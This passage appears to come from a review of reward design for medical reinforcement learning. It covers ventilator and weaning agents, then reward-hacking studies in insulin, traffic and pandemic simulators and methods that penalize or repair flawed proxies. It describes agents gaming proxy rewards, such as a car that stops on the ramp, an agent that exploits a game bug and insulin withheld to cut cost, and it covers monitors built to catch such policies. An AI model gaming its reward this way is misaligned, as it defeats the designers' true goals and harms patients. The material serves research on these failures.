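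The bonus shrinks with time only over a patient's whole record, but the agents learn from single hours taken from many patients. The patient variables that Yousuf and colleagues list also don't include the time already spent on the ventilator. An agent may therefore learn that a certain condition comes with a high hourly bonus, because patients in that condition usually came off the ventilator quickly, and estimate that the same bonus will continue for as long as the condition lasts.

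IntelliLung chooses ventilator settings but doesn't decide when to remove the ventilator, so it could prolong ventilation only indirectly, for example by giving more support than the patient needs. No one has reported an agent doing this. A reasonable way to check would be to compare, in a simulator, how long patients with similar measurements stay on the ventilator under different reward weights.

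A negative hourly reward can favor an earlier death, as can the step-by-step deduction in the 2022 sepsis reward. In the revised version, as Paper Notes describes it, a patient who dies has zero ventilator-free days, the same as a survivor who needed the ventilator for 30 days. The reward has no separate penalty for death. Suppose one patient dies after a day with four of the seven measurements out of range, and another survives after 30 days with two out of range. With equal weights and discounting, the first earns −12.2 and the second −28.6, so the early death scores higher. Few patients stay on a ventilator for that long, but they are among the sickest. A terminal penalty for death would have to be large enough to make survival score higher without outweighing the safe-range rewards again.

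### Higher scores, further from the doctors

All three agents in the first version outscored the clinicians' −8.83, with values of −6.90, −5.42 and −3.02. Yousuf and colleagues also measured how well each agent's choices fitted the recorded combinations of patients and settings, on a logarithmic scale where lower means less familiar. The results were −0.38, −28.53 and −38.13, so the agent with the best score was also the furthest from the records. The team preferred the agent with the smallest gain, which is sensible because fitted Q-evaluation relies more on extrapolation for the other two.

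They also found a weakness in a common safety check, which plots how often an agent and the clinicians choose each setting and treats similar plots as reassuring. For tidal volume, the plots looked similar, but the measure that takes each patient's condition into account was −11.77 for the preferred agent and −167.77 for the one with the highest score. An agent can give the right number of small breaths overall and still give them to the wrong patients. Plots like these are part of the evidence for DeepVent's safety.

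### A reward for lower pressure

Yu and colleagues put lung strain directly into the reward. Their agent, T-CQL, learned from 11,585 patients and 994,080 hours of pressure-controlled ventilation, in two-hour steps. It receives +1 for 90-day survival and −1 for death, and at each earlier step

r = 0.5 × (fall in APACHE II / highest APACHE II) + 0.5 × (fall in driving pressure / highest driving pressure)

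where the highest values are those in the dataset. Here the signs are the right way around, so improvement earns reward.

Lowering the driving pressure by half of the highest recorded value earns a reward of 0.25. The rewards for survival and death differ by 2, so without discounting, 0.25 is equivalent to a 12.5 percentage point increase in the chance of survival. As with potential-based shaping, the agent can't collect this reward repeatedly. But the term lacks the discount factor and doesn't reset the potential at the end of the episode, so it can change which policy is best. The designers seem to want this, since they treat lower pressure as a goal in itself.

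The agent also largely controls this part of its reward, because it can earn more by lowering the pressure, whatever happens to the patient. Kondrup and colleagues had removed FiO2 from their severity score for a similar reason. Including driving pressure is easier to defend, because high pressure is itself a likely cause of injury. But pressure that is too low lets carbon dioxide build up, and T-CQL would lose reward for this only if the severity score worsened or the patient died.

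Yu and colleagues tested for this trade-off on 98 *digital twins*, simulated patients whose heart and lung function they had calibrated with data from a hospital in Aachen. An agent had to keep oxygen pressure at or above 60 mmHg, carbon dioxide pressure at or below 60 mmHg, and peak airway pressure at or below 35 cmH₂O. T-CQL's reward did not include these limits.

| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation on records | Digital twins: all limits met | Digital twins: driving pressure reduced |
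|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% | 44.9% |

DeepVent scored far above the clinicians on the records but below them in the simulator. The simulator could be inaccurate for some patients, but it shows how a simulated patient responds to the agent's settings, while the records show only how patients responded to the settings they received. This result is a strong reason to distrust large gains that appear only in fitted Q-evaluation.

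T-CQL did best on both tests, though its lead over the clinicians in the simulator is small. The percentages match whole numbers of patients out of 98, which would mean T-CQL met the limits for 47 patients and the clinicians for 43. The reported margins of error cover differences between training runs, but not between samples of patients. T-CQL also has a different learning algorithm from DeepVent and uses the patient's recent history, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

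### IntelliLung's hospital study

IntelliLung is now in a prospective study, which follows new patients instead of using old records. The study began in May 2025 and should finish in December 2027, according to a trial listing on Syfrah (2024). The lead hospital has started recruiting, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

The study is observational. Its main aim is to find out how closely the settings that staff choose match the agent's recommendations, according to Tundra Space's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*. The European anesthesiology society (ESAIC) says on its *IntelliLung project* page that the researchers will include more than 500 patients and track ventilator-free days and survival. As with the AI Clinician, better outcomes among patients whose settings match the recommendations would not show that the recommendations help. Testing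 this would require a trial that randomly assigns some patients' doctors to receive them.

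## Ventilation guidelines as rules or rewards, and the choice of weights

Designers can reward safe treatment, or they can forbid unsafe treatment so that no expected reward can justify it. *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (den Hengst, Otten and colleagues, 2024) tests both approaches with the same guideline. *Learning to Behave*, den Hengst's 2023 doctoral thesis, describes the experiment in more detail.

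### One guideline, encoded twice

The team built on VentAI and its three settings (tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2), using 10,581 ventilation periods from MIMIC-III. Each setting has seven ranges, which gives 343 possible actions. The guideline comes from a trial in which smaller breaths reduced deaths among patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. Hospitals have since extended it to other ventilated patients.

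| Measurement or setting | Guideline | Encoded rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume, per kg of ideal body weight | 6 ml at the start | At most 8.5 ml | Filter |
| FiO2 and PEEP | Fixed pairs, such as 50% with 8 or 10 cmH₂O | Ranges, such as 50% to under 70% with 8 to 10 cmH₂O | Filter |
| Plateau pressure (in the lungs, at the end of a breath in) | At most 30 cmH₂O | The same | Shaping |
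| Blood pH | 7.3 to 7.45 | 7.2 to 7.5 | Shaping |
| Breaths per minute | 6 to 35 | At most 35 | Shaping |
| Oxygen saturation | 88% to 95% | At least 88% | Shaping |

On clinicians' advice, the team relaxed some of the limits, because the guideline is a set of recommendations, not a strict order. The action filter allows 72 of the 343 actions.

The other four rules describe the patient's condition, which the agent can influence only indirectly and often with a delay. Many patients also don't meet these rules when treatment begins, so no choice of ventilator settings could satisfy a ban on violating them. Den Hengst therefore used them for potential-based shaping. The potential is a constant c times the share of the four rules that the patient meets, and it is zero at the end of the episode.

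### Filtering during or after learning

A designer can train an agent without restrictions and then remove the forbidden actions from its policy. This takes little extra work, but the agent's estimates are still calculated as if those actions will be available later.

Suppose setting A leads to a condition where the best action is worth 20 but forbidden, and the best permitted action is worth 10. Setting B leads to a condition where the best action is permitted and worth 15. Ignoring discounting, the unrestricted agent values A at 20 and B at 15, so it chooses A. The filter then blocks the forbidden action, and the patient ends up with 10 instead of the 15 available under B.

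Applying the filter during learning avoids this. When the algorithm estimates what a future condition is worth, it considers only the permitted actions, so it values A at 10 and B at 15 and chooses B. Den Hengst found that this version had a significantly higher estimated return than the one filtered afterward. It also always followed the guideline, while the version filtered afterward sometimes broke it, because in some states the trained policy gave no probability to any permitted action and the program copied clinicians instead.

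### Safer settings and shaping that didn't help

The filter reduced the estimated return only slightly. According to fitted Q-evaluation, the filtered agents that always chose one action still did better than clinicians. But their effective sample size was close to zero, so importance sampling could not check this result, and a third method that combines the two depended entirely on fitted Q-evaluation. Agents that spread their choices over several actions had larger effective samples, and importance sampling scored them about the same as clinicians. The experiment shows that the filter enforces the guideline, but it gives little reason to expect fewer deaths.

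The filter did change the agent's treatment choices. In one set of 28,261 test decisions, the filtered agent never chose the three highest ranges of tidal volume, while the unrestricted agent chose them 18% of the time and clinicians 19%.

The filtered agent also never chose the three highest ranges of PEEP, which clinicians used in 3.6% of these decisions. This is harder to defend, because the guideline pairs the highest oxygen levels with a PEEP of up to 24 cmH₂O for patients whose lungs are failing badly. The agent's choices covered 18 combinations of FiO2 and PEEP and four ranges of tidal volume. That gives 72 possible actions, exactly the number the filter allows, so the filter seems to forbid high PEEP altogether. A likely cause is that one range of FiO2 can include levels for which the guideline recommends very different pressures.

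Shaping had no benefit at any value of c, and the estimated return fell sharply when c was 6. Den Hengst attributes the fall to the agent being able to collect 6 at each of 20 steps, for a total of 120, which exceeds the 100 for survival. That would be possible if the bonus were added at every step, but with the potential-based formula in the thesis, the additions over a stay can never total more than 6 in either direction. Either the code differed from the formula or the fall had another cause. It may have come from the problem with estimates that start at 0, which can make shaping favor treatments that are missing from the records.

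The shaping also provided little information to learn from. The recorded states met an average of 97.8% of the four rules, so at least 91% of the states must have met all four and had the same potential. The result is therefore weak evidence about shaping with a measure that varies more between patients.

### When to use a filter

A filter suits a rule that has no legitimate exceptions and governs something the agent sets directly. In the revised AI Clinician, a filter would have removed the hazardous choices that remained despite the 30-point penalty, no matter how misleading the records were.

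The same rigidity is harmful when the rule is wrong for a particular patient. An agent can accept a penalty in exchange for a larger expected benefit, but it can't override a filter. This filter also used the same 72 actions for every patient, regardless of condition. A designer can reduce the risk by loosening the limits, as the team did for tidal volume, but then the filter gives no guidance within them and treats 8.4 ml per kg as no worse than 6. If smaller breaths are better throughout that range, the reward should favor them.

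Targets for the patient's condition usually belong in the reward too, but they need to be defined carefully. The encoded rule for oxygen saturation has no upper limit, so a patient at 100% meets it even if the ventilator is supplying far more oxygen than necessary. Den Hengst suggests adding one to discourage high ventilator settings.

### One reward with six weightings

A preference in the reward competes with everything else the agent can earn, so its effect depends on its weight. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested this on COVID-19 patients from Dutch intensive-care units. They used 1,118 admissions, which lasted 12.8 days on average, and their agents chose PEEP and FiO2 every hour. The reward was

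R = w × intermediate reward + terminal reward

with w set to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8.

The intermediate reward has two parts, the P/F ratio and *dead space*. The P/F ratio is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by FiO2, and it shows how well the lungs take up oxygen. Dead space is the part of each breath that reaches no working lung tissue and so removes no carbon dioxide. The terminal reward covers death, length of stay and where the patient goes afterward. Roggeveen's team wanted to reward quality of life but had too little information about patients after discharge, so they used length of stay as a substitute.

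The paper's appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, lists the reward points. Each hour with a P/F ratio above 300 adds 3 points before weighting. The penalty for death in intensive care is 300 points in the first 72 hours, 200 from then until day 7, and 100 from day 7 to day 28. It rises back to 200 after day 28, for no stated reason. Leaving intensive care within three days adds 150 points, and going home from the hospital adds another 150.

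The best outcome is therefore worth 600 more than an early death. Without discounting, an agent needs 800 hours with the patient's P/F ratio above 300 to earn that much at a weight of 0.25, and 25 hours at a weight of 8. The six weightings range from rewarding mostly how the stay ends to rewarding mostly oxygenation.

At high weights, the reward also favors longer stays for patients with good oxygenation. The agent loses 50 points if a patient leaves intensive care just after day 3 instead of just before, but with a weight of 8, it gains 72 points for three more hours above 300. The agent doesn't decide when patients leave, so it could exploit this only indirectly.

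Some of the smaller reward terms are odd. As printed, the reward subtracts a point when a low P/F ratio rises by more than 20% and adds one when it falls, which makes sense only if "change" means the old value minus the new one. When a ventilated patient's dead space is above 3 ml per kg, the reward subtracts 2 points if the dead space stays the same but none if it gets worse.

The agent also controls FiO2, the denominator of the P/F ratio. If it cuts FiO2 from 60% to 40% and the patient's oxygen pressure falls from 90 to 74 mmHg, the ratio improves by 23%, from 150 to 185, even though the patient has less oxygen in the blood. Lowering FiO2 may still be right, since too much oxygen is toxic, but the higher ratio doesn't prove that the lungs have recovered.

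### Scoring a policy under other weights

Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models, varying the weighting, network size and other training options. Each model produced two policies, one unrestricted and one with a limit on changes in settings, making 138,240 in total. In the first evaluation, which used the weighting from training, 17,182 policies performed well.

The team then scored each of these policies under the five weightings it had not been trained on, a procedure they call *cross off-policy evaluation*. Only 9,635 passed, so 44% of the apparently good policies proved suboptimal when the weights changed.

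The reward formula suggests what failure means. For true policy values, the gain over clinicians is

w × (gain in intermediate reward) + (gain in terminal reward)

Suppose a policy scores 10 points higher than the clinicians on the intermediate reward and 15 points lower on the terminal reward. If the intermediate reward has a weight of 2, the policy's total is 5 points higher than the clinicians'. If the weight is 1, its total is 5 points lower. A policy can outperform the clinicians under one weighting and underperform them under another only if it does better on one part of the reward and worse on the other. This was probably true of many of the 7,547 rejected policies, at least according to the estimates.

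A policy can also pass while making outcomes worse. If it gains 100 on the intermediate reward and loses 20 on the terminal reward, its total score still rises by 5 at the lowest weight, 0.25, and by more at the others. A death in the second week scores 300 less than leaving intensive care that week and then going home, so a loss of 20 could mean almost 7 more deaths per 100 patients. Scoring each policy on the terminal reward alone would reveal this loss.

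Every weighting is tested on the same set of about 335 admissions, so a policy that looks good because a few patients happened to survive will benefit from those patients whatever the weights. With 138,240 policies to choose from, some will look good by chance. Roggeveen's team also found that one model with excellent scores in both rounds was biased against the combination of PEEP of 10 to 14 and FiO2 of 80% to 100%. They noticed the bias only by inspecting the model's estimates, and thought it could rule the model out for clinical use.

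*medR* (2026) removes mortality from the reward and uses it only to judge the resulting policies, so survival does not have to be weighed against physiology. The physiological measures must still be weighted against each other, and judging policies by mortality still depends on off-policy evaluation. In the paper's sepsis and ventilation experiments, a reward based on outcomes alone gave the lowest return.

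### A limit of one step

The second policy from each of Roggeveen's models could raise or lower PEEP and FiO2 by at most one range each at a time. It could recommend stopping ventilation only from certain settings. For patients not on a ventilator, it could choose any action.

This is an action filter that depends on the previous action. It rules out large jumps, whereas the loss term only discouraged abrupt vasopressor changes. But some patients deteriorate quickly and need a large increase at once. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can exclude the better treatment, and that this is why clinicians' choices sometimes scored higher than the restricted policy's.

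The team apparently applied the limit after training, since both policies came from the same model. If so, the model calculated its estimates as if it could make large changes later, and the restricted policy may enter conditions that it can't leave quickly enough.

### A weaning reward with seven constants

Weights matter just as much in *weaning*, which means taking a patient off the ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too late raises the risk of infection and oversedation. Removing it too early may mean putting it back, which is distressing and can prolong the stay. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation in Intensive Care* (Prasad, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) trained an agent on 1,800 admissions to decide every ten minutes whether a patient should be on the ventilator and how much sedation to give.

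The reward has seven constants, C₁ to C₇. Two apply to vital signs, one rewarding normal values and the other penalizing changes of more than 20%. Three apply when the patient is off the ventilator: a reward for removing it, a reward for each further step without it, and a penalty for each of the hospital's criteria that the patient fails. The criteria require a PEEP of at most 8 cmH₂O, oxygen saturation of at least 88% and FiO2 of at most 50%. The last two constants penalize time on the ventilator and going back on it.

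The constants have to be chosen together. The agent receives a reward of C₃ for taking a patient off the ventilator and a penalty of C₇ for putting the patient back on. Leaving the other terms aside, one cycle yields C₃ − C₇, so if C₃ is larger, the agent can gain by repeatedly removing and replacing the tube, which is the same flaw as in the bicycle reward.

In the test data, patients whose treatment matched the policy exactly never needed the tube replaced, and the number of replacements rose as treatment departed from the policy. Patients who are easy to wean could produce the same pattern. The paper reports that its methods show "considerable sensitivity to the relative weighting" of the parts of the reward.

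*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026) varied a similar reward in a simulator built from patient records. Raising the reward from 10 to 100 for meeting the criteria for tube removal helped several algorithms get patients to that point sooner, by about an hour in one case. But the agents also took more actions with no precedent among similar patients, and fewer patients met the criteria.

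Speed alone would have been a misleading measure. In one test with the standard reward, the algorithm with the shortest average time to meeting the criteria took 13.6 hours, but only 7% of its patients met them, and the average evidently left out the rest.

### Which rewards can the records support?

Two years after the weaning agent, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, asked which weights lead to policies that can be evaluated from existing records, rather than choosing weights first and then trying to evaluate the policy.

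They reduced the weaning reward to penalties for spending more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for having to reinsert the breathing tube, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. (The printed formula for the first penalty instead gives a bonus during the first 48 hours, presumably by mistake.) The reward is a weighted sum of the three, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.

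For each set of weights, the method trains a policy and uses importance sampling to estimate how much of each penalty the policy would incur. Multiplying these amounts by the weights gives the policy's value. The weights are *admissible* if the policy passes two tests.

The *consistency* test compares the policy's value with the clinicians' value under the same weights. The policy's value must lie between 1/(1 + ε) and 1/(1 − ε) times the clinicians', where the designer chooses ε. The reasoning is that clinicians are usually sensible, so a policy that scores very differently has probably exploited something the designer left out. For ventilation, ε was 0.9, so if clinicians score 10, the policy can score anything from 5.3 to 100. This range is wide, and it extends much further above the clinicians' score than below it. The test also compares only total scores, so a policy could pass while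 treating patients very differently from the clinicians.

The *evaluability* test checks how certain the estimate is. Its lower confidence bound, which falls when the estimate varies widely between patients, must be at least (1 − Δ) times the estimate. With Δ at 0.9, as in the ventilation experiment, an estimate of 50 needs a lower bound of at least 5. Both formulas are written for positive values and would need to be rewritten for a reward made only of penalties.

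If the designer's weights fail the test, the result gives an inequality that rules out some of the possible weights. The method finds the closest remaining weights, adds random variation, trains a new policy and tests again. After a set number of rounds, it averages the weights it has found.

Prasad and colleagues tried this on 6,883 admissions, with 3,883 of them reserved for testing. They started the search from four different rewards.

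| Starting reward penalizes | Effective sample size at the start | Effective sample size after the search | Final weight on long ventilation | Final weight on tube replacement | Final weight on abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Tube replacement only | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
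| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The search raised the effective sample size every time, but the starting weights affected it much more. A policy trained only to avoid long ventilation has an effective sample of two patients, so the records provide almost no evidence about it. Even after the search, the effective sample is only 13 patients.

Two of the final rewards put a negative weight on a penalty, which turns the penalty into a bonus. In the third row, the agent gets a small reward whenever a patient needs the tube replaced. No clinician would ask for that, but the search allows it because weights can have either sign. Requiring every penalty to keep its sign would be a simple fix.

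The admissible weights clustered around a large penalty for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favors caution about removing it. The paper notes that clinicians tend to be cautious in the same way, and that the result may reflect their bias. If doctors keep patients on ventilators too long, a reward meant to correct this will tend to fail both tests, because few patients in the records were taken off earlier. Failing the tests therefore shows that the records can't support the reward, which may still be right.

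A simulated HIV treatment task gave more direct evidence that the search can improve a designer's guess, because the researchers knew the true reward. They started with weights of equal size, −0.33 on the amount of virus and 0.33 on the immune cells that attack it. The search moved these to −0.11 and 0.57, close to the true values of −0.1 and 0.5. But the simulated doctor had learned from the true reward, so staying close to the doctor's behavior moved the weights toward that reward.

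Patient records can't show how to weigh an extra day on a ventilator against a higher risk of having the breathing tube reinserted, or comfort against survival. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest consulting the patient when choosing the reward and the model trained on it, since the patient may care more about survival or more about quality of life. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) offers a simple way to show clinicians what such a choice involves. It trains one policy only to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with more weight on deaths.

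## Simulated insulin dosing, traffic and pandemic control

Researchers can only estimate from patient records how an untried policy would turn out, but in a simulator they can run the policy and measure whether an agent that scores well on its proxy reward also achieves the true objective. The main medical example is insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, which researchers usually study alongside simulations of road traffic and the COVID-19 pandemic.

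### A simulated patient with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it. Too much can cause dangerously low glucose within hours, while too little leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels, kidneys and eyes over the years. In 2020 Ian Fox and colleagues extended a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, so that a reinforcement learning agent could control the dose. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a sensor that gives noisy glucose readings. Every five minutes the agent receives the last four hours of readings and doses and chooses the next insulin dose. An episode in later experiments lasts 5,760 steps, or 20 days.

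The usual measure of health in this simulator is the Magni risk. For a glucose level g in mg/dL it is

risk = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

and the agent's reward at each step is minus the risk.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 56 |
| 70 | 25 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 140 | 0 |
| 180 | 3 |
| 280 | 25 |
| 400 | 56 |

The formula penalizes a fall of 90 below the ideal glucose level as much as a rise of 260 above it, because low glucose is the more immediate danger. It even assigns slightly less risk to 180 than to 100, a normal level for someone without diabetes, so it encourages the agent to keep a margin against lows.

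This reward is never above zero, so it can favor an early death, like the ventilation reward that has no penalty for dying. A patient with an average risk of 13 loses about 75,000 points over 20 days, while one with an average risk of 100 who dies at the end of the first day loses only 28,800. The reward therefore needs a separate penalty for death, which in this example would have to exceed about 46,000 points.

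### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of when reward hacking occurs. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four environments: the insulin simulator, a traffic simulator, the Atari game Riverraid, and a model of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. They trained agents on the proxies and then measured the true objective.

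The proxies have three kinds of flaws. A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes everything that matters but gives some of it too much or too little weight. It has the wrong concept if it uses a different measure to capture the goal, such as average speed instead of travel time. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, such as speed on the highway but not on local streets.

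| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind of error | True objective fell as models grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of travel time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
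| COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they did worse on the true objective. In four of those five, performance dropped abruptly when agents beyond a certain size switched to a different strategy, a shift that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The trend in smaller models would not have predicted these drops.

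Only one of the four errors in weights caused a fall, compared with three of the four errors in concept and the single error in scope. These rates come from only nine hand-picked examples, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of error does harm in practice. Two agents can react very differently to the same flaw. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive and penalized shooting, larger agents mostly flew better, survived longer and so scored more points in the real game. Some agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anything.

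Besides enlarging networks, the study tried to make agents more capable with longer training, finer control over actions and better information. With finer control over acceleration in traffic, agents earned about the same proxy reward but did worse on the true objective. Giving agents better information through more COVID-19 testing had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, training on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true score, then lowered it as training continued. The table lists that proxy as harmless because the true score did not fall as networks grew, so its count of five harmful proxies out of nine is probably an underestimate.

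### The car that stops merging and the early lockdown

In the best-known case, an agent controls self-driving cars merging from a ramp onto a busy highway. The true objective is to keep average travel time and acceleration low. The proxy replaces travel time with average speed, which seems reasonable because faster traffic usually arrives sooner.

Agents with small networks merge and slow the other cars a little, while agents with large networks stop on the ramp and never merge. Stopping can raise the proxy reward, which is average speed. Suppose that 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the merge slows all 20 cars to 25 meters per second, the average speed is 25. If the car on the ramp stops and the others continue at 30, the average is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

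Each day, the COVID-19 agent tightens, relaxes or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The true objective combines health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy leaves out political cost. Agents with larger networks tightened restrictions much earlier than those with smaller ones. They kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was better for health and the economy. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public would have seen strict rules without an obvious sign of an epidemic, which could cause unrest.

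This failure is less clear-cut than the stopped car. The agent found a strategy that many epidemiologists would recommend, and whether it was worse depends on the size of the political penalty. That penalty is itself a rough stand-in for what the designers had in mind, because the simulator doesn't model protests or elections.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch such policies by comparing their actions with a trusted policy's. They rated each detector by the chance that it would give a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A detector based on the average difference in actions scored 89% on a highway bottleneck but 45% on the lockdowns. Another, based on the range of the differences, scored 88% on the lockdowns but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. An operator would therefore have to know how a policy was likely to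 fail before choosing a detector.

### Health or cost as the true objective

In the insulin case, Pan and colleagues made health risk the proxy and cost the true objective. They imagined a poorer patient who would choose the treatment with the lowest combined cost of insulin and hospital visits. Larger models reduced the health risk further but gave more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit for low glucose, the extra insulin cost more than it saved.

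One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, which would last a patient on 40 units a day three and a half months. By this measure, extra insulin is worth buying only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units. The "true" objective is also a proxy, because it leaves out the cost of treating the kidney, eye and heart disease that can follow years of high glucose. With that cost included, the treatment that looks expensive might be cheaper over a lifetime.

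Later papers use the same simulator but reverse the roles, making health risk the true objective and cost the proxy. An agent that saves money by withholding insulin now counts as hacking its reward. The researchers changed their minds about whose interest the agent should serve, or at least about which version makes a better test.

An experiment can show that an agent served one objective at the expense of another, but not which one is right. Putting glucose control ahead of insulin cost is easier to defend as a default, since few patients would accept very high glucose to save money. But cost also affects health, because patients who can't afford insulin sometimes ration it. A usable reward would probably need terms for both, and setting their relative weight would raise the same problem as weighing time on a ventilator against the risk of having to reinsert the breathing tube.

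### Why correlation gives little protection

Agents can hack a proxy reward even when it is positively correlated with the true objective. Pan and colleagues ran trained agents 30 times each and measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. Of the four environments they tested, only the merging car had a negative correlation. In the other three, the correlation was positive, often strongly so, and agents still hacked the proxy.

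The correlation describes how the two measures vary while an agent follows one policy. It may not hold under a new policy, which can raise the proxy in ways the old one never did. Among ordinary drivers, for example, faster traffic means shorter trips because they don't park on the ramp. Similarly, a severity score can predict death very well among patients under ordinary care and still be a poor reward, since an agent may find treatments that improve the score without improving survival.

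In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition. Suppose treatments A, B and C have true values of 3, 2 and 1, and a proxy values them at 3, 2 and 1.5. The proxy ranks them correctly, but switching from always choosing B to choosing A 45% of the time and C 55% of the time lowers the true value from 2 to 1.9 and raises the proxy value from 2 to 2.175. When an agent can choose among all such mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it is essentially the true reward on a different scale.

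Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that this is too strict to be useful and propose a two-part definition. A reward function counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In medicine, the reference policy would usually be the clinicians' own.

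This definition excludes cases such as training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward, which nobody would call a proxy. Its threshold is clear but low. Under it, an agent that achieves a tenth of the possible improvement over clinicians is not hacking its reward, however much effort it wastes on the proxy. An agent trained on records may also do worse than clinicians because it overestimates the value of rare treatments, and that failure would meet the definition even though the reward did not cause it.

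### Staying near familiar states

The correlation in the definition holds where the reference policy goes, so the agent should not stray far from there. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty based on how much the agent's mix of states and actions differs from the reference policy's. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence, here called D. To calculate D, one divides the share of time the agent spends in each combination of state and action by the reference policy's share, averages these ratios over the agent's own time, and subtracts 1.

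D rises steeply when the agent visits states that the reference policy almost never visits. If an agent spends 10% of its time in states where the reference policy spends 0.1%, and otherwise behaves the same, D is about 10. If the reference policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, D is about 100. Between these two cases, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure for such penalties, rises only from 0.37 to 0.60.

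If the correlation is r and the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy is P, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true objective ≥ (1/r) × [P − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. With r = 0.6, P = 2 and D = 5, the true gain is at least 0.35. With D = 13, the bound is negative, so the agent may have reduced the true reward. A weaker correlation requires a heavier penalty.

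Penalties of this kind, including those used to train chatbots, more often compare actions than states. A penalty on actions measures how much the agent's choices differ from the reference policy's in the same situation. This isn't enough for insulin, because an agent rewarded for low cost can give slightly less than the reference policy at every step. Each dose looks normal, but over days the small differences add up and glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. A penalty on states increases as glucose drifts.

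The table gives the true return, where values closer to zero are better. The proxies are treatment cost for insulin dosing, average speed for traffic, and a reward that ignores political cost for pandemic control.

| Policy | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 | −57.4 | −29.6 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.3 | −12.3 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unfamiliar actions | −74.8 | −1.3 | −12.3 |
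| Proxy with a penalty on unfamiliar states and actions | −47.6 | −1.2 | −11.2 |
| Trained on the true objective | −43.4 | −0.9 | −2.7 |

If the insulin figures are plain sums of the Magni risk over 5,760 steps, the agent trained on cost alone averaged a risk of 104 per step, equivalent to a constant glucose level of about 590 mg/dL, which is a medical emergency. The reference policy averaged about 13.

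With the penalty on states and actions, the insulin agent improved on the reference policy by 86% as much as an agent trained on the true objective, even though its reward was still based on cost. The penalty on actions alone prevented the disaster but produced no improvement. In the pandemic simulation, even the penalty on states and actions achieved little of the possible improvement, probably because managing a pandemic well requires reaching situations that the reference policy rarely reaches.

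These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true objective. A designer who could measure the true objective would not need a proxy. This is less of a problem than it might have been, because the method improved on the reference policy over a fairly wide range of strengths.

In the simulator, the agent can try anything and learn exactly how much proxy reward it brings. It has to stay near the reference policy because the proxy reward is unreliable elsewhere. Offline agents, by contrast, have to stay close to what clinicians do because their own estimates become unreliable when they don't. A medical agent trained on records has both problems, and more data would fix only the estimates.

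### Repairing a reward from comparisons

A penalty on unfamiliar states restricts the agent without correcting the faulty reward, so the result depends on having a good reference policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) try to correct the reward instead. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, learns a correction to add to a hand-written reward. This should take less feedback than learning a whole reward function from people's judgments.

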